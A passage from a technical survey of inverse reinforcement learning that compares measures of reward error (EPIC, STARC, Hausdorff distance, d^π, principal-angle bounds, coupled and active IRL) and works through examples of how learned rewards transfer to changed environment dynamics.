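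Limiting the size of the rewards therefore restores some protection. If all rewards must lie between −10 and 10, and the robot slips on one attempt in a hundred, S'-redistribution can change the reward for successfully reaching a room by at most 0.13, so the robot still ranks the rooms correctly when the floor dries. If it slips on one attempt in ten, the same limits are too loose. The reward for A can fall to 2.11 while the reward for B rises to 3.11, and the robot then goes to B and loses 1.

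The discount factor works in a similar way. In the stopover example, taking 1,000 off the second leg shifted the value of the route by 10 when the discount factor changed from 0.9 to 0.91. The shift is proportional to the adjustment, so reversing a preference worth 1 takes an adjustment of more than 100. Ruling out adjustments that large would prevent the reversal.

Another possible safeguard is to make rewards depend only on the state and action. This rules out S'-redistribution but not every transfer failure. Suppose the true reward is 3, 2 and 0 for choosing doors A, B and C, wherever the robot ends up. A learned reward gives 2.1, −6.1 and 0 for the three choices, plus 1 for every step the robot spends in room B. With γ = 0.9, those later steps add a discounted total of 9 for a robot that enters B.

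On the floor where one attempt in ten fails, aiming for A is worth 2.1 + 0.1 × 9 = 3, and aiming for B is worth −6.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 2. Both match the true reward. On the dry floor, A is worth 2.1 and B is worth 2.9, so the robot goes to B and loses 1. The learned reward is a shaped version of the true one, but the shaping includes an average over the slippery floor's transitions, so it no longer cancels when the floor changes, even though none of the numbers is extreme.

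The theorems also do not show how often transfer fails in practice. Adams, Cody and Beling report a comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin between IRL and methods that copy the demonstrator's policy directly. IRL often did worse when the reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed the same, but it did clearly better when the researchers changed the dynamics. A learned reward can therefore transfer better than a copied policy, even though nothing guarantees that it will work in the new environment. But describing learned rewards as independent of the dynamics is too strong, because the source environment's dynamics determine which errors the demonstrations can reveal.

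### One measure for several targets

Developers often don't know the target environment in advance, and Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC partly for that situation. Its regret theorem bounds the loss for R and R' with or without action 2, but the bounds are too loose to be informative. Developers could still take the EPIC distance of 0.54 as a warning, which they wouldn't get from the planning loss of 0.1 in the source environment.

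The EPIC distance also signals a problem in the slippery hall. With uniform coverage, the true reward and the misleading one are 0.68 apart, almost as far as unrelated rewards. The STARC distance for the source is correctly 0, because it measures the difference between the rewards only in the source environment.

EPIC's defenders can reasonably cite the flip between R and R' as a reason for caution. When the target environment is unknown, nobody can tell which direction will be worse there, and a distance that favours the worse direction in the source may favour the wrong one. But the two losses can still differ in any particular target.

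A small EPIC distance is also a demanding standard for IRL. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from any given state in the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling, the two changes that EPIC ignores. They consider such strict standards redundant for the methods they study, because demonstrations in one environment can't guarantee that a learned reward meets them. Demonstrations from several sufficiently different environments can do better, as *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows.

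Someone who can list the likely targets has the more precise option of computing a measure in each one and taking the largest value. If the measure is a STARC distance, the result is still a pseudometric, because taking the maximum preserves symmetry and the triangle inequality. For the two rewards in the slippery hall, the distances are 0 on the slippery floor and 1 on the dry one, so the maximum is 1.

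The planning loss allows the same treatment. For a set of targets T,

P_T(R̂, R) = max P_E(R̂, R), taken over every environment E in T.

If T contains both the three-action environment and the version without action 2, the result for R and R' is 1 in both directions. Each direction has one environment with a loss of 1, so the result does not reflect the smaller losses of 0.1 and 0.

But taking the worst case does not always make the distance symmetric. Let the true reward be (1, 0.9, 0) and the learned reward (0.5, 1, 0), and let T contain every environment in which two or more of the three actions are available. The rewards disagree only about the order of actions 1 and 2. Optimising the learned reward loses at most 0.1 of true reward, while optimising the true reward loses up to 0.5 of learned reward. When neither reward has ties, considering every pair of actions gives the same list of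 disagreements in both directions, but the loss from each disagreement can still differ because it depends on which reward is used to measure it.

The result depends largely on which environments T contains. The misleading reward passes with a loss of 0 if T contains only the slippery hall, but fails with a loss of 3 if T also contains the dry one. Including every conceivable environment would not be a safe default, because the transfer theorems would then apply. Without limits on the size of the rewards, demonstrations from the slippery hall alone would not be enough to certify any learned reward as safe across all of T.

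## Measures of error aimed at the target environment

Many IRL researchers bound the directed regret in the target environment instead of measuring a distance between rewards, but their methods need planning, knowledge of several environments or extra assumptions about the reward.

### Distances between sets of rewards

Theorists who study how much data IRL needs usually ask a method for the whole feasible set, because finding one reward that fits is trivial. They then have to compare the true set F with an estimated set F̂. A common choice is the Hausdorff distance, which builds on some measure d between single rewards:

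D(F, F̂) = max { max over r of min over r̂ of d(r, r̂), max over r̂ of min over r of d(r, r̂) }.

Here r ranges over the true set F and r̂ over the estimated set F̂. The first term is large if some r has no good match in F̂, and the second is large if some r̂ has no good match in F.

Although the formula covers both sets, D is guaranteed to be symmetric only if d is. When each set holds a single reward, D equals d(r, r̂). If d is the planning loss, the distance between the rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is therefore 0.1 in one order and 1 in the other.

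*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, by Zhao, Wang and Bai, describes two directed measures from earlier work. Metelli and colleagues took the policies that are optimal for r̂ and measured how much return they lose under r, starting from the state and time step where the loss is greatest. The measure includes states no policy can reach, so it suits researchers with a simulator they can start in any state.

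Lindner and colleagues measured the loss from the actual starting state, but they computed the policy for r̂ in an estimated environment and scored it in the true one. Zhao, Wang and Bai proved that this measure is zero whenever the estimate of the expert's policy is correct, however wrong the estimated transition probabilities are. The errors cancel because a reward that fits the wrong transition probabilities gives the right policy when the policy is computed with those same probabilities.

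In the paper's example, every action leads to state 1 in the true environment and to state 2 in the estimated one. The two rewards differ only by a constant at every step except the last, so the error that the measure misses is harmless. But the measure can also miss a harmful error. If the estimated floor were slippery and the real one dry, the learned reward that fits the slippery floor but sends the robot to room B on a dry one would pass this test.

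### A symmetric measure with a one-sided condition

Zhao and colleagues propose measures based on the value of a fixed policy π:

d^π(r, r̂) = max over h of E |V^π_h(s; r) − V^π_h(s; r̂)|.

V^π_h(s; r) is the return that π earns under r from state s and step h onwards, and the average is over the states that π visits at that step. Both rewards are evaluated on the same policy, so d^π is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Computing it takes only policy evaluation. A stricter version, d^all, is the largest d^π over all policies. It is also symmetric, but computing it requires a search over policies.

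To compare whole sets, they use a formula for the feasible rewards that goes back to Ng and Russell:

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s')] − A_h(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s].

V can be any bounded function of state and step, and A ≥ 0 determines how much worse each avoided action is. Each choice of V and A gives one reward under the true dynamics and expert policy, and another under the estimated ones. The distance between the sets is the largest d^π over all such pairs. It is also symmetric, and it is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance built on d^π, which compares each reward with the closest one in the other set.

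A small d^π doesn't make a reward safe to optimise. In the hall with three doors, let the true reward be (3, 2, 0) and the learned reward (3, 5, 0). If π always takes door A, d^π is 0, but a robot that optimises the learned reward goes to B and loses 1. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the condition that r̂ ≤ r for every state and action. If π is optimal for r, π̂ is optimal for r̂, and d^π(r, r̂) ≤ ε, then

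J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r̂(π̂) ≥ J_r̂(π) ≥ J_r(π) − ε.

The first step uses r̂ ≤ r, the second uses the optimality of π̂, and the third uses the small distance. The directed regret is therefore at most ε. For example, the learned reward (1.5, 1.8, 0) satisfies the condition and has a d^π of 1.5, and the robot loses 1 by going to B. The distance in this proof is symmetric, and the direction comes from the inequality between the rewards.

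The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward, larger where data is scarce, so that the inequality holds with high probability. The number of episodes it needs grows as 1/ε², so halving the error ε takes about four times the data. However, the guarantee only compares rewards with the same V and A, and the demonstrations don't show which V and A belong to the true reward.

The measure also lacks the invariance that EPIC and STARC provide. If π always takes door A, the d^π distance between (3, 2, 0) and its double, (6, 4, 0), is 3, and the double violates the condition.

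### Two experts and every target

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define success by regret alone. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of transition laws (each a set of transition probabilities) if, under every law in the set, the policy optimal for the learned reward loses at most ε under the expert's reward. This is the worst-case planning loss over a set of targets, except that returns include a bonus for acting randomly.

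Because of that bonus, an expert's exact policy determines the reward up to shaping. Rewards here depend only on state and action, so a shaping term has the form Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')], with the average taken under the expert's transition law. A term that has this form under one law may not have it under another. Earlier researchers turned this into a yes-or-no test for two experts with different transition laws. If only constants are shaping terms under both laws, the experts' exact policies determine the reward up to a constant, and the recovered reward then transfers to any transition law.

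Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing the test is not enough when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. Their example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in one state raises it by a small amount δ.

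Actions hardly matter in either environment, so both experts behave almost at random and are nearly optimal even for the negative of the true reward. The pair of environments passes the test for any δ above 0. But in a target environment where actions matter, an agent trained on the negated reward loses 4.81, where the true rewards can sum to at most 10.

They replace the test with principal angles, which measure how differently two subspaces are oriented. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Constants belong to both subspaces, so the first angle is always 0. The second angle, θ₂, is above 0 exactly when the environments pass the test, and a larger θ₂ means they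 pass by a wider margin.

Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. The learned reward is then ε-transferable to every transition law, with

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

The constants η and σ depend on the bonus, the environments and the range of possible rewards. In the two-state example, θ₂ is 3.8 degrees for δ = 0.1 and 0.37 degrees for δ = 0.01. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 900 in the first case and 98,000 in the second, compared with 2 for an angle of 90 degrees.

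The proof relies on a symmetric distance. Let ‖r − r̂‖ be the smallest L2 distance that shaping can achieve between the true reward r and r̂ in a given environment. The regret in that environment lies between (σ/2)‖r − r̂‖² and (1/2η)‖r − r̂‖². Since each expert is nearly optimal for r̂, the lower bound puts r̂ within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true reward in both experts' environments. These two constraints can be pictured as strips that cross at the true reward, with r̂ in their overlap. If the strips are nearly parallel, the overlap is long and r̂ can be far from the true reward. Ignoring constants, that distance is at most √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2), and the upper bound converts it into a bound on regret in any target environment.

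With one expert, the learned reward still transfers to nearby environments. The bound on regret depends on D² sin²θ_max, where θ_max is the largest principal angle between source and target and D is the greatest distance between two possible rewards. This is compatible with the earlier impossibility theorems because those theorems allow rewards of any size.

The constants make these bounds hard to use. With an entropy bonus of weight β and rewards no larger than R_max, the two-expert bound contains the factor exp(2R_max/((1 − γ)β)). For γ = 0.9 and R_max = β, this factor alone is about 485 million. Using the Tsallis entropy as the bonus instead avoids the exponential, but both bounds still grow as the expert becomes less random. Learning the reward also takes a lot of computation, because every update requires planning in each expert's environment.

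In a small grid, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gave one expert a north wind and the other an east wind, and collected between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. They tested the learned rewards in a south wind and on a windless grid where the actions had swapped effects. Stronger winds increased θ₂ and reduced the regret in both target environments, as the theorem predicts.

### Learning the reward and the target policy together

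A learner that already has data from the target can use it while learning from the source. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using only recorded data. The source data comes from an expert. The target data shows how states follow one another but contains no rewards. The target's transition probabilities, discount factor and bonus for randomness may all differ from the source's.

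The obvious method, which they call modular, learns a reward from the source, freezes it, and then solves the target. Their coupled method estimates action values for both environments at once. A correct action value satisfies a Bellman equation, meaning that it equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Let b₁(q₁) be the amount by which the source estimate q₁ fails its equation, and b₂(q₁, q₂) the same for the target estimate q₂, with the reward taken from q₁. The coupled method solves

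min over q₁, q₂ of max over l₁, l₂ of (λ/2)‖q₁‖² + ½‖q₂‖² + ⟨l₁, b₁(q₁)⟩ + ⟨l₂, b₂(q₁, q₂)⟩.

The functions l₁ and l₂ penalise any failure of the two equations, and λ controls how strongly the method favours small source values.

Both methods give the same answer with unlimited data, but when data is limited, errors in the estimated transition probabilities of the source and the target affect both. The modular method has an additional error, because any part of the source equation that the first stage leaves unsolved carries over into the target as if it were reward. Solving the two problems together adds a correction to the target equation that cancels this additional error to first order.

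Hao and colleagues also bound the regret in the target. For both methods, the squared error in the target values shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, and the regret is at most a constant times the unsquared error. Halving the bound on regret therefore takes 16 times as much data from each environment. Hao and colleagues say that coupling may not do better in a finite sample, and the bounds don't show that it always does.

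The experiments used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. The table gives averages for 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and a bonus weight of 0.05 in the target. Coupled-Offset starts from the modular solution and learns a joint correction to it.

| Method | Target regret | Squared error of target action values | Squared error of source reward |
|---|---|---|---|
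| Modular | 0.171 | 5.41 | 5.63 |
| Coupled-Offset | 0.168 | 3.26 | 18.62 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 3.17 | 4.76 |

Coupling cut the error in the target action values by 41% but the regret by less than 2%. With all states weighted equally, the squared error in the value of the learned policy fell from 83.4 to 6.7. The methods chose nearly the same actions, so coupling improved policy evaluation more than planning. A more accurate estimate of the policy's value still matters to a hospital deciding whether to use it.

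In the Coupled-Offset row, the reward has over three times the squared error of the modular reward in the source, yet its policy does slightly better in the target. Squared error is a crude measure here because most of the difference comes from a poor estimate for the no-treatment action, which shifts the recovered rewards of all the actions in a state together. A distance that canonicalises rewards first might rank the methods differently.

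The method also relies on an assumption to remove the ambiguity that makes transfer hard. It selects one reward from the feasible set by fixing the average reward of an "anchor" policy in every state. In the experiment, the anchor policy was to give no treatment. If the assumed anchor rewards are wrong, the recovered reward can fit the source environment perfectly and still fail in the target, no matter how much data the learner has.

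### Choosing where to watch the expert

More varied demonstrations can reduce that ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. This makes sense when changing the environment is cheap and the expert's time is not, as in a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions. Given a finite set T of environments, the objective is to find the reward r̂ with the smallest value of

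max over P in T of [V*_P(r) − V_P(π_P(r̂); r)].

V*_P(r) is the best return under the true reward r in environment P, again including a bonus for randomness, and π_P(r̂) is the optimal policy for r̂ in P. The objective is thus the directed regret in the worst target environment.

The method assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, it computes a matrix H_P that shows how strongly the optimal policy would respond to a change in each combination of weights. The response to shaping is zero, so observing behavior in that environment cannot reveal it. The learner adds up the matrices of the environments it has used, then picks the environment that would add the most information. The matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of it.

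Villin and colleagues prove that after this warm-up, the worst regret in T falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many reward dimensions the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. For a target environment outside T, the bound has an extra term for the reward dimensions that matter there but that no environment in T reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce this term.

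In one experiment, they randomly generated sets of ten training environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments. In the "uniform" sets, the environments differed from one another about equally, while in the "arbitrary" sets some were similar to each other and others were unlike the rest. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100.

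| Method | Uniform | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier adaptive method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

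Using several environments mattered most in the uniform sets, where choosing among them carefully added little. In the arbitrary sets, actively choosing environments cut regret by about a third compared with taking each in turn. IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's policy, which is further evidence that a learned reward does not automatically carry over to other environments.

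A second experiment used 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes where walls cut off every goal. An expert who wanders evenly through such a maze shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same.

The version without a warm-up did best in both experiments, although the regret guarantee doesn't cover it. The method also requires planning in every environment it uses, and so far Villin and colleagues have tested it only in environments small enough to solve exactly.

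### How the measures compare

The table compares these measures with EPIC, STARC and two losses from Lazzati and Metelli. "Target dynamics" means that the user needs the target environment's transition probabilities or data from that environment.

| Measure or method | Planning | Target dynamics | Direction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | No | Symmetric | Regret vanishes as the distance does, given enough coverage |
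| STARC | No, only policy evaluation | Yes | Symmetric | Limits the worst loss between any two policies from above and below |
| Hausdorff distance | Depends on d | Depends on d | Symmetric if d is | Every reward in either set has a match in the other |
| d^π with r̂ ≤ r | No, if a near-optimal policy is available | Yes | Symmetric distance, one-way condition | Regret of at most ε |
| Greedy loss | No | No | Directed | Exact loss of immediate reward only |
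| Planning loss in the target | Yes | Yes | Directed | Exact worst-case regret |
| Two experts and θ₂ | Yes, in the experts' environments | No | Directed | Regret of at most ε in every target |
| Coupled learning | Yes, in the target | Yes | Directed | Regret shrinks with data if the anchor is right |
| Active IRL | Yes, in each environment used | Only for targets in T | Directed | Regret shrinks with demonstrations in T, with a fixed extra term elsewhere |

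### Can a directed measure avoid planning?

The greedy loss can be computed without training a policy because it counts only immediate rewards, but shaping can distort it. In the earlier example, the shaped bonus of 9 for entering room C doesn't change a planner's choice, but the greedy agent goes to C and loses 3. Applying STARC's value-based canonicalisation first would remove the shaping. The greedy choice would then be only a one-step improvement on the fixed policy used for canonicalising, and need not be optimal.

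Zhao and colleagues' pair of conditions comes closer, since checking them requires only policy evaluation and a comparison of rewards, given a policy that is nearly optimal for the true reward. The expert provides this policy in the source environment, but in a new target environment someone has to find an expert or plan once with the true reward. The same policy can then be used to check any number of learned rewards.

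The analysis by Villin and colleagues suggests another way to plan only once. When a learned reward is close to the true one, its regret in environment P is approximately ½uᵀH_P u, where u is the error in the reward weights and the matrix H_P is computed at the true reward. Computing H_P takes one planning run, and estimating the regret of each learned reward then takes only a matrix multiplication.

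The three-action rewards R = (1, 0.9, 0) and R' = (0, 1, 0) show how far the approximation can be trusted. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, it gives a loss of 0.14 for optimising R' when R is true and 0.10 for the reverse, close to the exact losses of 0.12 and 0.13. With a weight of 0.1, it gives 1.19 and 0.0003, while the exact losses are 0.13 and 0.67. When an agent optimises this hard, the approximation can't be relied on even to show which loss is larger, unless the learned reward is already very close to the true one.
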